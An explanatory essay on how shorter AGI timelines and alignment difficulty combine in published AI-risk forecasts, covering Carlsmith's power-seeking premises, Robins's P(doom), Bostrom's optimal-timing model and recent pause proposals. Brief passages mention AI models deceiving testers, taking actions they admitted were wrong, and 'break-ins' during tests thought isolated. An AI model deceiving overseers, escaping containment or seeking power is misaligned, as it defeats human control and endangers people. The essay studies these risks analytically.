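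Forecast dates can also move when little has happened in the world. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. It attributed most of the change to improvements in its model and less to new evidence. The group now assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. A forecaster who copied the later date into the two-paradigm example would lower their estimate of the chance that language models lead to AGI, even though the group hadn't reported any failure of language models. The correction might still matter for alignment, because if AI speeds up research less than the group had thought, it may also help alignment researchers less.

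## When is it a mistake to treat the two as one update?

A shorter timeline always leaves less time for AI safety work, but it is only sometimes evidence about how hard that work is. People who confuse the lost time with evidence about difficulty can go wrong in four ways.

The easiest mistake to make is double counting. In the earlier example, a forecaster lowers the chance of success from 67% to 33% because researchers will have done only a tenth as much work when AGI arrives. If the forecaster then says that alignment has become harder and lowers the chance again, to zero, the forecaster has counted the lost time twice. The second cut would be right only if the forecaster had also learned that alignment needs ten times as many researcher-years as previously thought.

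Double counting can also happen between people. Suppose the forecaster stops at 33%, then hears a respected colleague say that alignment looks harder than it did last year, meaning only that there is less time. The forecaster takes the remark as a technical judgment and triples their estimate of the required work, which lowers the chance of success to 17%. If the colleague then sees the 17% and becomes more pessimistic, the same lost years have been counted a third time.

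Forecasters also make a mistake when they infer from an earlier AGI date that alignment will take more work, if the reason for the earlier date has no bearing on how hard alignment is. Suppose a government decides to pay for enormous data centers, and AGI now looks three years closer. Researchers would have three fewer years to solve alignment, but the decision is not evidence that they have more to discover. Optimists make the reverse mistake when they hear that AGI is 40 years away and conclude that alignment can't be very hard.

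Changes in difficulty and timelines sometimes cancel out. Suppose researchers find a shortcut that makes alignment ten times easier, but in the same month AGI moves so much closer that they will do only a tenth as much work before it arrives. A forecaster's estimate of the chance of success stays at 67%, so they report no change. But with so little time left, an extra year would now raise that chance much more than before.

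Finally, people may expect a delay to remove difficulty that more time wouldn't reduce. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 50% and assumes that a treaty doubling the time until AGI would halve that risk. If 30 of those 50 points come from the possibility that nobody can reliably control minds much more capable than their own, even a very long delay would leave a 30% risk when AGI arrived. Extra years also help little if a developer knows how to make a system safe but skips the work for fear of a competitor, as in Dickens's scenario.

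### A date in the first premise

These mistakes are especially easy to make when an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several claims, because the date may appear in only one claim. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. He assigned each of six premises a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

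| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
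| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new total, so readers can't see how much of the increase came from the date. Raising the first premise's probability alone can't explain the whole increase, because even setting it to 100% would bring the product only to 7.9%. Carlsmith must also have raised the probability of at least one later premise or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

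Carlsmith invites readers who disagree with his forecast of AI progress to substitute their own probability for the first premise. Many people would now choose something close to 100%, because they expect such systems within a few years. If they change nothing else, their overall estimate of the risk is about 7.9%. But the third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, also depends on the date. Carlsmith gives it 40% partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress" on alignment, so a reader who expects to have five years can't simply keep his 40%.

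For example, suppose the 40% is an average over possible arrival dates. Suppose also that there is a one-in-three chance the systems arrive before 2045, in which case the difficulty premise has a 60% chance of being true. If they arrive between 2045 and 2070, the premise has a 30% chance. A reader who is certain of early arrival should use 60%, which raises the product to 11.9%.

The next two premises may need to change as well. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that the damage stays below $1 trillion, partly because he expects a good number of warning shots first. He also thinks a slower takeoff would give people a better chance of preventing total disempowerment. A reader who expects an early date to bring fewer warnings and a faster takeoff might raise the probability that damage exceeds $1 trillion from 65% to 75%, and the probability that total disempowerment follows to 50%. The product would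 then be 17%, more than twice what the reader got by changing only the first number.

These adjustments aren't double counting, because a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true has to change when the meaning of one of those premises changes. Carlsmith makes this kind of adjustment in an appendix, where he reduces the argument to three premises. He lowers his probability for the difficulty premise from 40% to 35% because he has dropped the premise that people will have strong incentives to build the systems.

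An early date doesn't have to make every later premise more likely. Carlsmith notes that timelines affect how much we can learn about future risks from present-day AI. A reader who finds today's models well behaved, and expects systems built soon to resemble them, might therefore assign the difficulty premise a lower probability on learning that the date is near.

Some arguments bear on difficulty regardless of when advanced AI arrives. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the reasoning behind Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that AI systems will therefore pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Similarly, money is useful for most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible,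 it refused to consider giving everyone tumors for research.

A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do, especially after the break-ins of 2026. But anyone who finds the wider argument convincing should lower the probabilities of both premises and leave the first of the six unchanged. Thorstad also restates all six premises as unconditional claims. This does no harm in a paper where their probabilities aren't multiplied, but anyone who put Carlsmith's numbers beside the restated premises could easily forget that the 40% is conditional on an assumption about the date.

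### Eleven claims and nine numbers

A more recent estimate gives probabilities for two successive years, so readers can see which ones changed. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) considers eleven claims, collected by the debate host Liron Shapira, that would each be a reason not to expect doom. They include the claims that AGI isn't coming soon, that AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace, and that "superalignment", or aligning superintelligent systems, is a tractable problem. Robins gives nine probabilities, because the claim about pace is merged with another about safe development and the claim that pessimism about AI is bad reasoning gets no number.

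Multiplying together the chances that all nine are false would give less than 7%. Robins gets 42.2% because his calculation has two routes to doom:

0.95 × 0.99 × (0.505 × 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.495 × 0.20) = 42.2%

The first two numbers are the chance that AGI comes by 2040 and the chance that AI can go far beyond human intelligence. The 0.505 inside the brackets is the chance that such an AI is physically dangerous, does not become good simply by being intelligent, tries to take over, and defeats attempts to align it. There is then a 70% chance that nobody stops it and a 99% chance that it doesn't spare humanity. The other route covers the cases where at least one of those four conditions fails, and Robins gives these a 20% chance of ending badly.

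The order of the calculation makes each number conditional on the ones before it, but Robins words only some of the claims that way. In the merged claim about safety and pace, Robins explicitly supposes that a misaligned AGI has emerged and asks whether people could identify and stop it, but doesn't specify when. The claim that superintelligence will spare humanity is conditional on the system being unaligned, and the claim about peace is conditional on people having solved superalignment. Robins attaches no condition to the claim that superalignment is tractable, although a date matters most for that claim.

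Between 2025 and 2026, Robins lowered the probability that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%, but left tractability at 20%. That is reasonable if "tractable" means that a solution exists, but then the calculation omits whether people find it in time. If "tractable" means people will solve the problem before superintelligence arrives, a nearer date should probably have lowered the 20%. Lowering tractability to 15% would have raised the total by about 1.5 points.

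Robins's explanation fits both readings. He suspects that permanently controlling much smarter beings is impossible "even in principle", which no delay would change. He also hopes researchers will discover better techniques, which takes time. The value of a delay depends on how the remaining 80% divides between these possibilities. His numbers imply a 44.4% risk if AGI arrives by 2040. A long enough delay could reduce that to about 20% if the whole problem is a lack of time, but wouldn't reduce it at all if the whole problem is impossibility. The 20% would come from things that go wrong after people solve alignment.

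The two years of figures also contain a real case of changes canceling out. Robins's estimate of the risk if AGI arrives by 2040 barely moved, from 44.2% in 2025 to 44.4% in 2026. He had become less confident that intelligence makes AI morally good, partly because models had taken actions that they admitted were wrong. That change alone would have raised the risk to 49.4%. But the year's warning shots had made him more hopeful about stopping a misaligned AGI, which lowered it by five points. Someone who saw only the two totals would think he had learned only that the danger was closer.

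The headline number is even harder to interpret. It rose from 3.38% to 17.42% mainly because Robins changed how much he deferred to other people, but readers might attribute most of the rise to shorter timelines because AI progressed very fast that year. In 2025 he had reduced his own estimate more than tenfold, citing superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), the apparent calm of AI developers and officials, and humanity's record of surviving predicted dooms. In 2026 he deferred only to the superforecasters, giving their 0.88% a weight of 60% and his own 42.22% a weight of 40%. Applying this new method to his 2025 probabilities gives about 15.5%, so the change in the date accounts for less than two points of the 14-point rise.

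### When one number is enough

Someone who must act by a fixed date, and can influence neither the date nor the research, can treat shorter timelines and greater difficulty as one update, because both lower the chance that the alignment work will be finished in time. Suppose a government has to decide by Friday whether a company may switch on a powerful new system, and there is a 33% chance that the alignment work is finished. The government should refuse whether the chance is low because the researchers started late or because the problem is extremely hard.

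Breaking an estimate into stages can also make it less accurate. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for multiplying the probabilities of five stages to reach a 2.6% risk of extinction or disempowerment. Harms accused the blogger of what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy", which has three parts. People don't adjust the probability of each stage enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

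Carlsmith had similar worries about his own six premises, which is partly why he wrote the shorter version. That version also gives about 5%, although he admits he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises. He warns that with fewer premises, people may not notice how many things have to go wrong. Someone who wants only the chance of finishing in time could reasonably estimate it directly, then check the answer against a longer calculation.

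Combining difficulty and timelines into a single number is a mistake once people have more than one way to improve the odds. Suppose two countries each have a research program with a 30% chance of aligning AGI before it arrives. The first country's researchers have a sound method but probably won't finish in time, while the second's will certainly finish but are using a method that probably doesn't work.

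| | Current plan | Two-year delay, same method | Same date, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method, too little time | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Enough time, doubtful method | 30% | 30% | 50% |

The first country should seek a delay. If it switches methods, it will have to start again, and its chance of success will fall to 10%. The second would gain nothing from a delay spent on the same method, so it should switch. An adviser who told both governments only that they had a 30% chance would have given them no reason to act differently from each other. Even if neither country can change the date, the distinction matters, because only the second should switch methods.

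In practice, people may need both. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to stop building toward superintelligence until researchers have better methods.

Harms also objects to counting a possible ban as a reason to be less worried. The first stage of the Bentham's Bulldog estimate gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, which includes the chance of a global ban. Harms argues that people have to choose a ban, and that treating it as part of a low p(doom) makes the choice seem less urgent. The blogger told Harms that "ever" meant any time until the very distant future, so a forecast that AGI will come ten years sooner barely affects the first stage. It should affect later stages, such as the 70% chance that researchers invent adequate methods if ordinary training fails, even though the estimate includes no date.

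### Questions that separate the two

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave his own probabilities for the three-premise version: 85% for the systems arriving by 2070, 95% for alignment being much harder, and 95% for the resulting catastrophe, which multiply to 77%. When Carlsmith asked how much the numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, Soares replied that humanity's odds would be much better. His pessimism therefore depended a good deal on how much time he expected people to have, even though the second number looks like a judgment about the problem itself.

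Anyone can ask a forecaster, "Would your estimate change if AGI arrived ten years later?" A large change suggests that the forecaster is worried about time. If the estimate hardly changes, they may think the problem is insoluble or the approach is wrong, or they may already expect people to have plenty of time. It helps to say why AGI is late, since a forecaster who imagines that language models have failed is answering a different question. One wording that avoids this is "Suppose a treaty delays AGI by ten years, and the technology is otherwise just as you expected."

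When someone says that the latest news makes alignment look harder, one can ask whether they would still think so if their timeline hadn't changed. A forecaster who has just seen a new model deceive its testers might well say yes, but one who has just heard about a data center subsidy should say no. One can also ask how much work they think alignment needs and what they would have said a month earlier. They can answer with a place on Olah's scale instead of a number of researcher-years. If they put alignment at "Apollo" both before and after the news, by "harder" they probably mean that there is less time.

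People don't always remember what they used to think, so it is better to write down the parts of an estimate in advance. Robins's changes are easy to follow because he had published his probabilities a year earlier. Software can also help. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, where people can enter their own probabilities and see how sensitive the total is to each assumption. Someone who changes one number still has to consider whether the others depended on it, as with Carlsmith's first premise.

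A forecaster whose overall risk estimate hasn't moved may have shortened their timelines and become more optimistic about current methods, so that the two changes canceled out. Asking "Did anything make you more optimistic?" can reveal this. Anyone who expects a delay to help should also be able to say what researchers would do with the extra years. They could finish testing their current method if it is sound, but otherwise they would need to look for another one.

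## How much does the arrival date change the risk in published forecasts?

Most published forecasts give one number for the risk from AI and another for the date of AGI, without linking them. Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, linked them in 2022. He estimated the chance that AGI would arrive in each of five periods, and the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in that period.

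| AGI arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Risk if it does | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 points |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 points |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 points |

The contributions add up to 50.45%, which agrees with the overall risk of about 50% that Lifland had started from.

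Earlier arrival raises the risk in this forecast, but not by much. If Lifland had become certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, his estimate would have risen only from about 50% to 60%. A forecaster who starts with this table, moves to those dates and reports a risk of 75% must therefore have changed the conditional risks too. At least 15 points come from something other than the date, such as evidence that alignment needs more work, and the forecaster should be able to say what it is. If the forecaster moves to 2025–2030 but still reports about 50%, they must have lowered the risk for that period by about ten points, which cancels the effect of the earlier date.

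Lifland based the conditional risks on the different ways people might succeed. He gave a 10% chance that alignment is not very hard and common-sense precautions are enough. He gave another 20% to people solving it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems. A final 20% also requires hard technical work, but governments and companies slow AI down, giving researchers a long time to work with systems they can learn from that are not yet catastrophic.

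The overall effect of a later arrival date is mild, but it is an average over cases in which extra time matters to very different degrees. Extra years hardly matter if alignment is easy. Lifland thought they mattered most where success depends on technical work without much help from governments, though a later AGI might leave researchers less time with powerful systems. He was unsure whether extra years would help where success depends on coordination. A later date would probably bring more warning shots, but by then the leading developers might be people who didn't care about alignment at all.

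The arrival date in the table isn't a strict deadline for solving alignment, either. When a reader asked whether the forecast implied that a misaligned AGI always causes a catastrophe, Lifland said he hadn't meant that. A fairly weak AGI might be misaligned without destroying humanity, though people would very likely have to solve alignment at some point. If they may still have time to do so after the first AGI arrives, changing its arrival date should affect the risk less.

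The forecast is now mainly of historical interest. AGI did not arrive before 2025, but removing the row for that period changes the total only to 50.3%. Lifland's expectations have changed far more. In 2022 he gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving by 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that by April Lifland's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the company developing it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. In November, Lifland made a larger change, moving his forecast for AI that could take over AI research to 2027.

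The April update gives new arrival dates but no new risk estimates for each date. Moving nearly all the probability in the old table to before 2030 gives a total risk close to 60%, but that combines Lifland's new dates with his old risk estimates, and the update and the table use different milestones.

### Have risk estimates followed the dates in surveys?

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023. The date by which the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. The median researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%. If most people reasoned like Lifland, that estimate should have risen a little as the expected dates moved closer.

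That question told researchers to assume that such machines would eventually exist, so an earlier date couldn't raise the answer just by making the machines more likely to be built. It could only shift probability from late arrivals to early ones, as in Lifland's table. So it may seem that AI researchers don't think the date affects the risk.

But the effect may have been too small to see. In Lifland's table, moving AGI from 2040–2060 to 2030–2040 raises the risk from 50% to 55%, an increase of a tenth. The same proportional increase would raise a researcher's estimate from 5% to 5.5%, and most people giving a rough guess would still write 5%.

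A group's median can also stay the same while its members change their minds. For example, five researchers might put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. If the two most worried researchers hear that AGI is closer and double their estimates, the mean rises from 13.6% to 25.6% while the median remains 5%. The researcher in the middle may also have revised their views in ways that cancel out. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals than the 2022 one, so the two medians come partly from different people.

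To find out how individuals reason, a survey would have to ask the same people for their dates and risks more than once, or ask each person for a risk under several dates, as Lifland did. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts is better suited to this than a survey that recruits new respondents every year. Even then, a correlation between early dates and high risks wouldn't show that one caused the other. People who think AI will be extremely powerful may both expect it sooner and fear it more.

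### How long would it be worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that the risk falls at a certain rate as safety research advances, rather than examining what people believe about time and risk. He then works out when people should launch superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available if the patient waits, but the disease may kill the patient first.

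In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch of superintelligence would let medicine keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years, and a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the risk of failure was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

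People can also wait, and then the answer depends on how fast the risk falls. Write p for the risk of launching today and g for the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year. The yearly death rate is m before the launch (1/40) and n after a successful one (1/1,400). With r = −ln(1 − g), the delay that gives people alive today the longest expected lives is

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)].

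For example, if the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% of its value each year, r is 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years. By then the risk is just under 19%. About a fifth of the people alive today will have died of other causes, but the average person can expect about 910 more years of life from today, compared with 700 if the launch is immediate.

People should stop waiting at that point because the harm from waiting another year has become equal to the benefit. Another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but it would also expose everyone to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. That harm is also about two points, after allowing for the people whom a failed launch would have killed anyway. With a higher starting risk, people take longer to reach the same stopping point, so a starting risk of 80% leads to a delay of 13.8 years.

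The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and all assume a starting risk of 50%. The formula gives the risks at launch.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when progress on alignment is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is very fast, the risk soon falls too low to justify more waiting. At 1% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile because the first year removes only half a percentage point of risk, and more than that share of the population dies in the meantime. Learning that alignment is harder can therefore lengthen or shorten the best delay. If progress turns out to be 10% a year instead of 50%, the best delay more than doubles, but if it turns out to be 1%, the best delay is zero.

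Bostrom's formula also assumes that waiting long enough would remove nearly all the risk. Suppose 30 of the 50 percentage points of risk come from a problem with no solution, and the other 20 shrink by 10% a year. The best delay then falls from 9.4 years to 4.2, and people launch with a 43% chance of catastrophe. They launch sooner because more of the risk is permanent, and because everyone would die of old age if they never launched.

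Lifland's 2022 estimates of risk fall from 60% for arrival in the late 2020s to 50% for arrival around 2050, or by a little under 1% of their value each year. Someone who put those numbers into Bostrom's formula would conclude that people should launch immediately, despite a 60% chance of catastrophe. Yet Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible. His 2022 figures are the risks he would expect if he knew the arrival date, and a pause that researchers used well could lower the risk much faster.

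### Whose lives count?

The model's most important assumption is that only people alive today matter. Bostrom presents this as one perspective among several. He had also planned to analyze which timing would minimize existential risk, but left that for later work that he says may never happen. He acknowledges that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best for minimizing that risk.

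In the 50% example, if the aim is to give humanity the best chance of surviving, deaths from old age drop out of the calculation because other people are born, and only dangers that could end humanity before the launch count. If these amount to 0.1% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls to about 1%, even though the technology, the date of the first AGI and the rate of safety progress are unchanged.

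Even for existing people, the results depend heavily on how much they value the distant future. If they discount each future year by 3%, the best delay in the 50% example rises only slightly, to 11.3 years. But without any safety progress, the same discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching, because a few ordinary decades are then worth more than a 50% chance of living 1,400 years. Old and sick people should usually prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people, because they have less time to wait.

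### Why pause late?

Bostrom advises moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing before deploying it fully. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects progress to be rapid at first and to slow once researchers have solved the easier problems.

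In one of his scenarios, AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next 12 months, and 5% a year after that. A starting risk of 50% falls to about 30% by the time AGI exists, and the best pause, which lasts 1.3 years, brings it down to about 16%. Ten years of work before AGI therefore lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and 16 months of work during the pause lower it by another 14.

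If people could also choose when to build AGI, the best choice in this scenario would be to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years before launch. The risk at launch would then be 26% instead of 16%. In Bostrom's calculation, the extra ten percentage points of risk are worth accepting because about 22% of people alive today would otherwise die during the ten years before AGI. Someone mainly concerned with preventing human extinction would see the same numbers as a good reason to wait.

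The pause also gives people time to find out how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, people don't know the risk when AGI first exists, but they can run imperfect tests as they make the system safer. The best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and otherwise keep waiting. Testing raises the average delay from 3.9 years to 5.1 in one scenario and lowers it from 6.3 years to 4.2 in another.

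All these rates of progress are illustrations, and the argument for pausing late depends largely on the burst of progress after AGI. That burst requires that researchers can study an AGI safely. If Yudkowsky is right that some failures appear only once a system is strong enough to succeed, the critical try may happen when researchers begin running the system at the start of the pause, rather than at launch. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests that developers believed were isolated.

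One critic objected to Bostrom's hope that advanced AI would reduce other dangers, calling it "blind faith" while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Bostrom also worries that enforcing a pause could require a totalitarian level of control, but the critic replied that governments already control nuclear material without this and that large data centers are no harder to control. Bostrom warns too that a pause could build up an overhang of chips and algorithms, but the critic thought this described a failed pause.

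### A decade on paper

Bostrom thinks the value of a pause depends heavily on who organizes it. A leading company can stop without anyone's permission, but only until its competitors catch up, and they are just a few months behind. A government can stop its own companies for longer. An international agreement could last longest, but he also thinks it would be the most likely to become permanent or to drive development into secret programs.

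In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement. The group asks the United States and China for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would increase their systems' capabilities slowly and in the open. According to Axios, Kokotajlo wants the companies to share everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their safety work.

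Arrival in 2040 would be about 13 years later than Lifland's latest median of 2027. How useful those years would be depends on when they come. If developers stopped at today's models and resumed in 2039, researchers would gain a lot of serial time but very little experience with more capable systems. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the proposal, wants the approach to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of the single year it might otherwise take. That would lengthen the learning window as well as the lead time. If each repair took four months, developers would have time for about 30 rounds of learning from failure in a decade, compared with three in a year.

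The plan's critics mostly doubt that it would happen or that it is needed. Semafor's *View* reports that supporters of faster AI progress reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The columnist is more sympathetic, noting that the plan pauses frontier development for only a couple of years and still allows enormous economic growth. But he or she compares the plan's picture of world leaders setting aside politics and greed to a fairy tale, and calls some of its methods for preventing cheating far-fetched.

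Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. In *AI 2040*, countries cooperate before the United States seriously regulates its own companies. The AI Futures Project has since suggested that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, which depends less on diplomacy.

### Six weeks and three days

Anthropic's delay at the end of November is much smaller, but it has begun. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a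 few months apart.

Lifland's group estimated how much Anthropic's six-week delay in training a new model would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic didn't stop its other research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better algorithms, which the new model will benefit from when its training starts.

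A calculation with Bostrom's rates gives a rough estimate of how much such delays could reduce the risk. It starts from a risk of 50% and assumes that the launch of a dangerous system is actually postponed by the stated amount.

| | Launch moves by two and a half days | Launch moves by six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Long before AGI, with the risk falling 10% a year | 0.04 points | 0.6 points |
| Just after AGI exists, with the risk falling 70% a year | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |

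If Bostrom is right that safety progress speeds up sharply just after AGI exists, a six-week pause at that point would reduce risk over ten times as much as one long before. But even that pause would lower the risk by less than half a percentage point if other research continued and the pause delayed dangerous systems by only two or three days.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that could cause a longer delay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects the 14-day rule, if Anthropic keeps it throughout takeoff, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about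 two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model and found that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 37-day and 126-day delays are both longer than a single waiting period because the rule applies to each new model. They are still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The pretraining delay happens once, so it doesn't build up.

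Delaying a release may not slow research. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns. The halt gave OpenAI more time before the public could use the model, but a company can often keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

### What happens during the delay

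Anthropic is also reassigning staff, which adds to the benefit of delaying dangerous AI by some days. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It is also improving its training data and, before using major new algorithms, checking whether they would make models harder to monitor.

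These transfers could easily matter more than the postponement. If 2,000 people work on AI safety, two and a half extra days give them about 14 person-years of work. A hundred people who move to safety do that much in about seven weeks, and they add more if they stay. Many of them will work on security instead of alignment, and those who used to build more capable models will need time to learn a new field. But their move also leaves fewer people making AI more capable, which may delay dangerous systems a little further.

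Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had asked for this kind of change in September, after companies temporarily slowed some of their work. He told Fortune (2026) that the companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. He also wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

Anthropic's delay doesn't meet that last condition. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. Before its shares went on sale, the company had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The critic takes this as some evidence that the delay is real, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. But the critic also sees it as a reason not to treat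 the November announcement as a new sacrifice. Anthropic had released new models on September 22 and November 9, so its customers already had recent models to use.

Others object mainly to the size of the delay. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared him to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day rule, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

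Amodei and Lifland both think AI may soon be able to take over AI research, but they want delays of very different lengths, largely because they disagree about how much work alignment requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he wrote in a later essay that AI can be built safely and that stopping would be a mistake. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, more than any company or country can gain alone.
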